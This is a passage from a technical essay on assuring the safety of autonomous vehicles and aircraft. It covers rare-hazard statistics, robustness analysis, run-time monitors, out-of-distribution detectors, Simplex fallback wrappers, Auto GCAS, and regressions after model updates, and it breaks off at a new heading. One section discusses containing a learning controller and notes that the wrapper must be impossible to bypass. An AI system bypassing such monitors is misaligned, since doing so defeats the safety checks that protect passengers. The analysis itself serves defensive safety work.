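| The same chance after 10,000 more events | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Doubling the test programme removes nearly two thirds of the novelty in the first case but almost none in the second. A team can tell which case applies by counting the types seen twice.

### Many rare dangers at once

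At a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) drew a similar contrast, using miles instead of events. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, the team has seen every type about ten times and, with luck, has fixed them all. The second car has 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, the team sees only 1% of them. After it fixes those, the car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

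Before the repairs, both cars have the same record of about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. The first team has seen almost no types of surprise only once, so the estimated chance that its next surprise is a new type is close to zero. The second team has seen about 990 types only once, so its estimated chance is 99%.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a self-driving car safe. In statistics, a heavy-tailed distribution is one in which many rare outcomes together carry substantial weight. No single type matters much, but once the team has dealt with the common dangers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the rare ones. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares test data to a million lottery tickets, which would probably not include a jackpot,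 although the jackpot is in some sense the most important outcome. Many of his examples involve only ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a portable one both combine a person with a stop sign, yet a car should wait for the worker to turn the sign and need not wait for the other person once the way is clear. Combinations of ordinary things far outnumber the things themselves, which is a good reason to expect a heavy tail.

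It has not been proven that surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman put a question mark after the words "heavy tail distribution" on a 2018 slide. A developer's log of surprises, sorted by type, would help considerably to settle the question for that developer's cars, but outsiders often lack even the mileage. IIHS notes that operators other than Waymo release few figures or none, and that no national rule requires them to. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be unaffordable, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

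### Computing which deviations a design tolerates

A developer can also work out from the design how far the world may depart from E before R fails. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of environment deviations under which it still satisfies a given requirement. The paper contrasts this with ordinary verification, which checks only whether the requirement holds in the expected environment.

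The braking car from the first section, which detects an obstacle 30 m ahead, can still stop in time if only friction falls, to about 0.51, or if only the detection distance falls, to about 24 m. With friction of 0.55, it needs about 28 m to stop, so it avoids an obstacle detected at 30 m. On dry asphalt, it can also stop for an obstacle detected at 25 m. But if friction is 0.55 and it detects the obstacle at 25 m, it hits the obstacle. A list of separate safety margins would miss this, so the result has to be a set of combinations of conditions.

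*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the sets of environmental deviations that a system with a finite number of states can tolerate. It models the machine and its environment as diagrams of states connected by arrows, which represent permitted actions. A deviation adds arrows to the environment's diagram, so the environment can do things the system's designers did not expect. The method finds the largest sets of added arrows with which the system still meets its requirement. Engineers can exclude arrows that represent physically impossible actions.

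Their main example is the Therac-25. The nurse is expected to type "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, press enter, wait for the message that the beam is ready, and press "b" to fire. The requirement is that a metal part called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet this requirement when the nurse behaves as expected. But if the nurse types "e", goes back with the up arrow, types "x" instead and continues quickly, the Therac-25 can fire before the flattener has rotated into position. The Therac-20 has a hardware lock that prevents this. In the tool's analysis, the Therac-20 was strictly more robust, and the Therac-25 matched it once the researchers had changed the software to ignore the keyboard until the flattener was in place.

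(Jackson put these accidents down to programming errors. In the model, the machine meets its requirement for as long as nurses type in the expected order, so the same accidents look like an external threat. Which description fits depends on whether the original E allowed for nurses who correct their typing, and a sensible E would have.)

The computation is demanding because, in the worst case, the number of sets to examine is 2 raised to roughly the number of environment states times the number of machine states. With the simplest kind of requirement, five environment states and four machine states give about a million sets, and doubling the environment to ten states gives about a trillion. Meira-Góes and colleagues use shortcuts that skip redundant cases, but a city street has far more states than a keyboard with five relevant keys.

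Even with faster computers, the method could only find deviations that rearrange states and actions the engineer has already put in the model. It can find that typing "e", up and "x" is dangerous, although nobody had thought of that sequence, because all three keys were in the model. It can't find a danger involving something outside the model, such as a power cut. It therefore handles Koopman's unusual combinations of ordinary things well, at least in small systems, but can't handle new things at all.

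For controllers that learn by trial and error, researchers use search instead of exact computation. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) run simulations to look for the smallest change in the system's conditions that makes it break a requirement. They report that their search is effective at finding small changes that do this. If the search finds one, the engineer knows that the safety margin is thin. If it finds none, such a change may still exist.

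### Generating scenarios instead of waiting for them

Simulation can also reduce the number of miles that must be driven to estimate how often rare failures occur. Most road testing is uneventful driving, and DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* makes the same point about testing for rare failures in general. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the software fails in 2% of simulated cut-ins. The estimated rate is then one failure per 500,000 miles. Two thousand simulated cut-ins give as much information about this danger as 20 million miles of driving. But the frequency of cut-ins has to be measured in real traffic. If they actually happen once every 2,000 miles, failures will be five times as common as estimated.

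Testers must also choose the scenarios. They might start with a general one, in which a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h, and then generate specific cases by picking values from those ranges. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on this step, all published before 2023. They looked for methods that cover the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and that help shrink the set of hazardous scenarios. They concluded that scenarios from the existing methods do not comply with ISO 21448.

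Their breakdown of the methods suggests why. Researchers most often derived scenarios from recordings of real traffic, which are realistic but start from situations somebody has already met. Others used optimisation, for instance to find the cases that leave the car least room to drive. Both groups concentrated on moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, and gave less attention to the road itself, temporary changes such as construction sites, and the weather. Waymo's troubles with floods and closed lanes fall into the areas that received less attention. Methods based on expert knowledge, or on systematically combining small elements, covered all of these areas.

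Random generation made up a negligible share of the articles. Yet a related standard, ISO 34502, which ISO (2022) published in the same year as ISO 21448, has an annex on constrained random testing as a way to identify unknown critical scenarios. The neglect is understandable, since most random scenarios are dull. But a method that looks only where an expert or an optimiser expects trouble will tend to find trouble of the expected kind. (Generators have changed since 2022, and the review can't speak for the newer ones.)

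### When the world changes after the sample

The 3/n bound and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that the future resembles the sample. Suppose that a fraction q of future miles is of a kind the fleet has never driven. The record contains no information about those miles, so the worst-case limit on the failure rate becomes

(1 − q)·3/n + q

With 275 million clean miles, the first part is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If just one future mile in ten million is of a new kind, the second part adds 10, and the limit is ten times the human rate. The worst case is absurdly pessimistic, because it treats every new mile as fatal. If one new mile in a hundred were fatal, the addition would be only 0.1. But an engineer who prefers the smaller figure has to argue for it from knowledge of the car and the new conditions, since the 275 million miles don't favour either. (All this supposes that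 the software is the same as in the test; an update raises the separate question of whether the old miles still count.)

Good-Turing estimation has the same limitation. It gives some information about conditions that are, in the previous section's terms, foreseeable but missed, because some of the rare types that already exist tend to appear once in the log. But a log from San Francisco in 2016 could not have contained any sign of the rental scooters that filled the city's pavements in 2018. Expanding to a new city causes a similar problem even if nothing in the world has changed, because the fleet starts drawing from a different distribution.

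Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, separates uncertainty inherent in a phenomenon, such as sensor noise, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Sampling is well suited to the first kind. Pinto argues that autonomy adds to the second, because the system has to interpret surroundings that a human operator used to interpret, and its designers can't easily set bounds on those surroundings in advance.

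The best defense of statistical evidence is that an overall failure rate already includes the rare types. In Koopman's second example, the team can estimate the total rate to within about 6% from 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, even though it has seen only 1% of the types. If that rate is acceptable, nobody needs to know what the other 99% are. This argument seems right for average harm if conditions stay the same. It is less reassuring about a danger that strikes many cars at once, because even a long record may not include such an event. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts a net reduction in harm as a starting point but not as sufficient.

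Another approach is to measure events more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles can be enough to assess injury and crash rates if the car has no injuries or crashes in that distance. Victor, Kusano and colleagues studied Waymo's first million miles without a human driver and found no reported injuries, two collisions comparable to those in a national crash database, and 18 minor contacts. By the 3/n bound, no injuries in a million miles is compatible with a rate of up to 300 per 100 million miles. The rate of reported injuries for human drivers is 77, so a million miles is too few to show that the cars do better. Waymo's later mileage is large enough for a much better comparison. Drawing conclusions about deaths from injury data, though, requires assuming that a car with fewer minor accidents also has fewer fatal ones. This assumption may fail, since a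 car that rarely has minor collisions could still drive into floodwater.

The remaining reply is to keep sampling after release. Many changes reach a fleet gradually or in one place first, so a developer who watches for new types of event can revise the estimates before most of the cars are exposed. ISO added a clause on observation after release to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. How much continued sampling helps depends on whether the first few encounters are mild enough to learn from.

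## Run-time monitors and fallback behaviour

Developers can prepare a car for untested conditions by installing a run-time monitor, which checks the system's inputs, state or outputs during operation. If the monitor raises an alarm, it can trigger a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or handing over control. This can work even for conditions the developers did not foresee, provided that the monitor detects the problem and the fallback is safe in that situation.

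### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check that the system is inside its operational design domain, for instance by comparing a car's position with a map of approved streets. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) shows how to calculate the share of out-of-scope uses that such a check catches. Suppose that half of all uses outside a component's intended scope occur in cars that have left Germany, and that a location check recognises 99% of those. The check then catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all out-of-scope uses. Domain checks cover only conditions that the developer has listed and the system can measure. For example, a car may have little information about how slippery the road is until it brakes.

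Detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't need such a list. They look for distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a learned component and the data it receives in use. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and it is the obvious candidate for handling situations nobody anticipated.

Another kind of monitor checks each proposed action before the system takes it. It uses a model of how the system moves to predict where the action would lead, and blocks the action if the result could be unsafe, whether or not the scene looks unusual.

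According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, classifies monitors by whether they inspect a network's input, its output or its "situation representation", meaning its internal picture of the scene. The paper finds established methods for monitoring inputs and outputs but none for the internal picture. It proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that normally support it are absent, because an image can look normal and produce a confident prediction without them.

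### Scores and thresholds

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to compute the score from a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes.

One way uses the classifier's confidence. The network gives each class k a raw value z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

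p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score is the largest of these probabilities. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an image logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the score is 0.95. With logits of 1.2 and 1.0, the score is 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would raise an alarm.

The other way uses the distance between images' features, the numbers the network computes for each image just before its final step. The detector stores the average features of each class and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images' features vary little.

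Developers can set the threshold using only familiar data. For example, letting 95% of familiar inputs pass fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

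### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In a million scenes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| All scenes | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 0.2%. In general, if r is the fraction of scenes that are unfamiliar, c the fraction of those that the detector catches, and a the false-alarm rate, then

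share of alarms that are correct = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·a)

Catching every unfamiliar scene would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, because familiar scenes produce nearly all the alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct.

At one scene per second, this detector raises a false alarm every 20 seconds. Few people would ride in a car that stopped that often, and a fleet that referred every alarm to a remote assistant would create a backlog like the one in San Francisco even on an ordinary day. After an alarm, the chance that the scene is unfamiliar is still only about 1 in 500, up from 1 in 10,000. That may justify easing off the accelerator, but hardly an emergency stop.

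Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Waiting for three alarms in a row will therefore probably prevent fewer false alarms than it would if the detector's errors were independent. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.0125%, and about 41% of the triple alarms would be correct.

A more promising approach is to treat the alarm as one piece of evidence among several. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a simulated unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position from the images. A separate statistical model combines the images, the network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier movements into a running probability that the aircraft is within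 the 2 metres. When a detector flags an image as unfamiliar, the model stops treating that image as reliable evidence of position. The aircraft needs to intervene only if the overall probability drops too far, so a single false alarm has little effect.

Nobody can measure the example's 95% catch rate for a real system, either. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* points out that developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate, but to measure its catch rate they would need a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, which they do not have. Benchmarks give some idea of the catch rate, and the results are discouraging. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based methods on 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, the methods missed over 60% of the unfamiliar images. At a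 catch rate of 40%, the share of correct alarms in the example falls to 0.08%.

### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch the network's errors, and that an input's unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error. It defines a network's scope as the set of inputs the network handles correctly, which may include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones.

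In their example with brightened photographs, a classifier labels 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become unfamiliar. A detector that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

They then asked how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would provide. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew which images came from the familiar collection and which they had added. They paired two network designs with 27 sets of added images, for 54 scenarios in all. Some sets contained new kinds of object, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and some contained images altered to fool the network. In most scenarios with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more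 than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on the altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

On a real road the gap would probably be far larger. Their test sets contained plenty of unfamiliar images, whereas in the example above only 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Suppose a network gets 1% of familiar scenes wrong and every unfamiliar scene wrong. In a million scenes it makes 9,999 errors on familiar scenes and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliarity catches about 1% of the errors. (A defender of such detectors can reply that ordinary testing exposes errors on familiar scenes, so developers have a chance to prepare for them. This is a fair point, but only for errors that somebody has found and done something about.)

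Li and colleagues object instead that the usual detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may not learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could flag dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and the detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Confidence-based detectors measure uncertainty about which label to choose. A familiar photograph can produce such uncertainty if it contains several objects, and a strange one may produce none.

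These criticisms partly conflict. If a familiar but ambiguous photograph lowers the network's confidence and triggers an alarm, the alarm is false by Li and colleagues' standard but correct by Guérin and colleagues' standard whenever the network gets the label wrong. A detector can therefore be poor at recognising new things and still be useful for catching mistakes. Later work such as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) has adopted the error-based standard, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to aircraft that land by camera. This standard seems better for safety because wrong outputs cause the harm. However, researchers can count errors only on labelled images, and they have none for conditions nobody has foreseen.

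Li and colleagues also tested the popular remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects.
- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the new objects resembled the examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else", could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
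- Larger networks improved matters slowly. Even the largest had features that left over 5% of error on a hard test, which no detector using those features could remove.

Some of the poor results come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class that the network had seen in training. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper nevertheless presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) agrees that a classifier's features are not always suitable and instead uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Li and colleagues had found that a detector based on one such model can also fail badly.

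*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks and found a more specific weakness. When a foreign object is hard to detect, most methods do worse if it looks unlike the part of the image the network uses. In a classifier of reddish skin lesions, for example, the Mahalanobis detector was much better at detecting red ink marks than black ones. This is a problem in unforeseen conditions because an unexpected object may look unlike anything the network uses.

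### Switching while recovery is still possible

Checks on the next action avoid the question of familiarity altogether. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain in detail. It combines an untrusted main controller, which may be a neural network or a human being, with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. It runs through the same steps many times a second:

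1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

A monitor that checks only whether the predicted state is safe can miss a failure that is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

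To put this formally, let x be the current state, u the proposed action, b(x) the backup controller's action, and F(x, u) the state that follows. A is the set of allowed states, such as those in which the car has not hit the wall. K is a smaller set of recoverable states, which has to satisfy two conditions:

K ⊆ A, and F(x, b(x)) ∈ K for every x in K

The switching rule applies the proposed action u if F(x, u) ∈ K and the backup action b(x) otherwise. A system that starts in K then never leaves it, because u is applied only when the monitor has checked that it leads to a state in K, and the second condition guarantees that b(x) does too. Since K lies inside A, the system never reaches a forbidden state.

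For the braking car from the first section, assume for simplicity that the brakes act at once. The backup controller brakes fully, so the recoverable states are those with

gap to obstacle ≥ v² / (2·μ·g)

At 15 m/s on dry asphalt, the car needs 16.4 m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 1.5 m between checks at constant speed. With a gap of 20 m, the predicted gap at the next check is 18.5 m, so the main controller may continue. With a gap of 17 m, the predicted gap is 15.5 m, which is less than the stopping distance, so the backup controller brakes immediately and the car stops with about 0.6 m to spare.

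Engineers can work out K in advance for a car and a wall, but they often can't for more complicated systems. In those cases, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre at every step and checks that the simulated path stays in A and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. The further ahead it simulates, the more any model error grows. With this method, even the backup controller need not be trustworthy, because if it fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the system can follow the last one that passed the check.

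(A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant, and frequent switching wears out the machinery. A related method, active set invariance filtering, makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe.)

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to fighter jets, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, writes that the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to reduce crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up hard.

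Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and during the third call Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

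According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but a list of saves cannot confirm this, because it leaves out any crash the system failed to prevent. The individual saves are still strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive, for example, would almost certainly have crashed without it.

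The designers worked hard to avoid false alarms. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, to avoid interfering, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

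Auto GCAS avoids the base-rate problem by waiting until the last moment. Pilots often dive towards the ground and nearly always pull up, so an alarm at the start of each dive would almost always be false. With a second and a half left, few innocent explanations remain. A detector of unfamiliar images can't use this approach because it has no equivalent last moment.

Auto GCAS does not need to identify why the pilot has failed to pull up, but its designers knew in advance exactly what harm to prevent, and they had a map of the ground. Simplex is a defence against a foreseen harm even when the cause is unforeseen, but it offers no protection against a harm that A leaves out.

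### Containing a controller that learns

The argument for Simplex does not depend on how the main controller chooses u, so it holds even for a controller that learns a new policy every night. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. A fixed wrapper can therefore protect against some internal threats as well as external ones.

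The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users upload programs to control a swarm of small robots, filters each program's commands to keep the robots from colliding. It treats the programs as black boxes because checking every one in advance would take far too long. Researchers use similar filters in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The alternative is to penalise dangerous actions during training, but this does not guarantee safety once the system is in operation. Researchers still do not know how best to include a filter in training.

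The guarantee covers only what A describes. A learning car inside a collision-avoidance wrapper will not hit a wall, but it may learn to drive to the wrong address or block junctions. The car must also be unable to alter or bypass the wrapper.

The wrapper also needs an accurate estimate of the true state. If the part that learns is the vision system, and it fails to detect an obstacle 17 m ahead, a wrapper that relies on the same system will calculate a large gap and let the car drive on. The wrapper therefore needs its own source of information, such as a radar. Auto GCAS uses its terrain map and the aircraft's navigation instruments.

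### When the model is wrong

The wrapper's prediction F and its recoverable set K both depend on assumptions about the environment. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a wrapper that calculates with the friction of dry asphalt still brakes only when the gap has shrunk to about 17 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. They propose allowing for a range of disturbances and requiring that the system stay recoverable under all of them. For the car, this might mean designing for friction as low as 0.2. With a sensor range of 30 m, its top speed would then be about 39 km/h, compared with 73 km/h if the design assumed dry asphalt. The lower speed would apply even in summer. A domain check can reduce this restriction by selecting the cautious friction value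 only in cold weather, but the car then depends on the check.

The assumed friction range can also be wrong, since some ice has a friction coefficient below 0.2. The wrapper therefore still relies on an assumption about the environment, but it makes that assumption easier to examine. The developer has to defend a stated lower limit on friction, which is much easier than defending every decision of a large neural network.

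### When stopping is dangerous

The usual fallback for a driverless car is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a state where the remaining danger is as low as circumstances allow, such as parked on the hard shoulder. Stopping is easy to model mathematically because a stationary car stays where it is, but this makes the car safe only if nothing else in the model moves. On a real road, another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a fast lane, and stopping on a level crossing or in rising water is also dangerous.

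Reaching a safer stopping place demands more of the car. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, while reaching the shoulder may require finding a gap in traffic and changing lanes. The car may no longer be able to do this if the alarm went off because the vision system failed. The manoeuvre that leaves the car in the safest place therefore tends to depend most on the equipment that may have failed.

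Aircraft and spacecraft often cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe area and moving to a safe orbit as alternatives. Even a well-proven recovery system like Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A fallback therefore has its own operational design domain, and something has to check that the system is inside it.

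Fallbacks can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One design handles the most critical danger first, which may mean entering that airspace. A single system that handles both dangers together can produce a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more to develop.

In some places no fallback is safe, so an autonomous system has to avoid getting stuck there. Human drivers learn not to enter a level crossing until there is room on the other side. If a driverless car's developers define stopping on the tracks as a forbidden state, the monitor will hold the car back until it can get clear.

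## Updates by developers and the evidence they invalidate

Run-time monitors and fallbacks are also software, so a developer's update can break them along with the rest of the system. After every update, somebody has to show which of the old test results still apply, even though a small change rarely ruins a system.

A learned component that improves on average can start to fail on cases it used to handle. A change to one component can disrupt another that relies on it. An update can also pass every test because no test measures the property that changed.

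### Better on average, worse on some cases

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. In research on learned models it is also called a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate, NFR, as a share of all N test cases:

NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 96%:

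| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 93% | 2% | 95% |
| Old version wrong | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 96% | 4% | 100% |

The update fixes 3% of the cases and breaks 2%, so accuracy rises by one point, from 95% to 96%. Those two accuracy figures are compatible with any negative flip rate (the share of cases the update breaks) from 0 to 4%. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the rate would be 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make, which here is half.

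The new version makes fewer mistakes, but it may be more dangerous for a while. The developer may have kept the car away from junctions where the old version failed, or warned the remote assistants about them. Nobody has taken such precautions for the 2% of cases that only the new version gets wrong, which the team still lists as cases the car can handle. The error rate also gives every case equal weight, so a misread parking sign counts as much as a missed pedestrian.

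Flips happen because training lowers the average error but, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out, does not constrain the model's output for any particular input. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found regressions in language software after even the slightest changes to the training process.

### Measurements in language models

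Flips are harder to count in language models because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If two versions each get a question right 70% of the time, asking each once will produce a negative flip (old version right, new version wrong) in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of trials, even though accuracy has not changed.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test items to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted an item as reliably regressed only if its success rate showed a statistically significant fall of at least 20 percentage points. As a check, they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and no item met the criteria by chance.

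| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items improved | Items regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

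These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The fall in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol came almost entirely from formatting, and was only 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that allows surface differences. A human reader might not notice the formatting changes, but a program that reads the model's output might stop working.

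In older measurements on open models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reported flip rates of over 60% for some updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Summarisation tasks produced many of the flips because their scores are continuous, so even a slightly worse summary can count as a flip.

### Training and routing to avoid flips

A developer can treat an update as a constrained problem, which is to make the new model as accurate as possible while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a set limit. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* approximates this by distillation, in which the new model also learns to imitate the old one. Training then minimises

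error on the task + λ · (difference from the old model's outputs)

where λ sets how much the imitation counts. If λ is too large, the new model copies the old one's mistakes as well. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, also reduce flips, probably because the models' individual quirks partly cancel out, but running several models costs more. *MUSCLE* instead trains a small add-on, called a compatibility adapter, which cut the flip rate by about 40% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and mostly kept the gain in accuracy.

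Another approach, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions in its survey of remedies, keeps the old model in service and chooses between the old and new answers case by case. This requires knowing which answer to trust. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's own confidence was the best predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed more often added useful information. No sign worked best for every update. The code tests produced only 10 to 40 flips per update, so those results are uncertain. The method also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which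 customers of a commercial model may not have.

### Two chips that lost contact

An older example of an altered interaction is a software release that Tesla recalled in 2021 because it could make cars brake for no reason. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the cars had two computer chips, one of which could go into a low-power sleep while the car was parked in "Sentry Mode" or waiting in "Summon Standby Mode". With the new release, the chips could lose contact as the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on one of the chips then ran less consistently and sometimes assigned other vehicles a negative velocity, which could trigger a false collision warning or automatic braking.

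Automatic emergency braking is a run-time monitor with a fallback. The update gave it bad information, so equipment meant to prevent collisions raised the risk that a following car would hit the Tesla from behind. Tests of the networks on recorded video would not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only after a particular sequence of events on the real chips.

Tesla released the software late on Saturday 23 October to customers testing an early version of its driver-assistance system. Complaints started the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it turned off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by that evening and tested a correction overnight, and Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports that were or might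 be related to the fault, and of no crashes. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. According to an earlier version of Tesla's report, all but 17 of the vehicles then listed had the correction by 29 October. All had it by 12 November.

This is Tesla's own account, but the response looks quick and sensible. It briefly left some drivers without automatic braking, but that is less dangerous than braking at random in traffic.

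### An update that users liked

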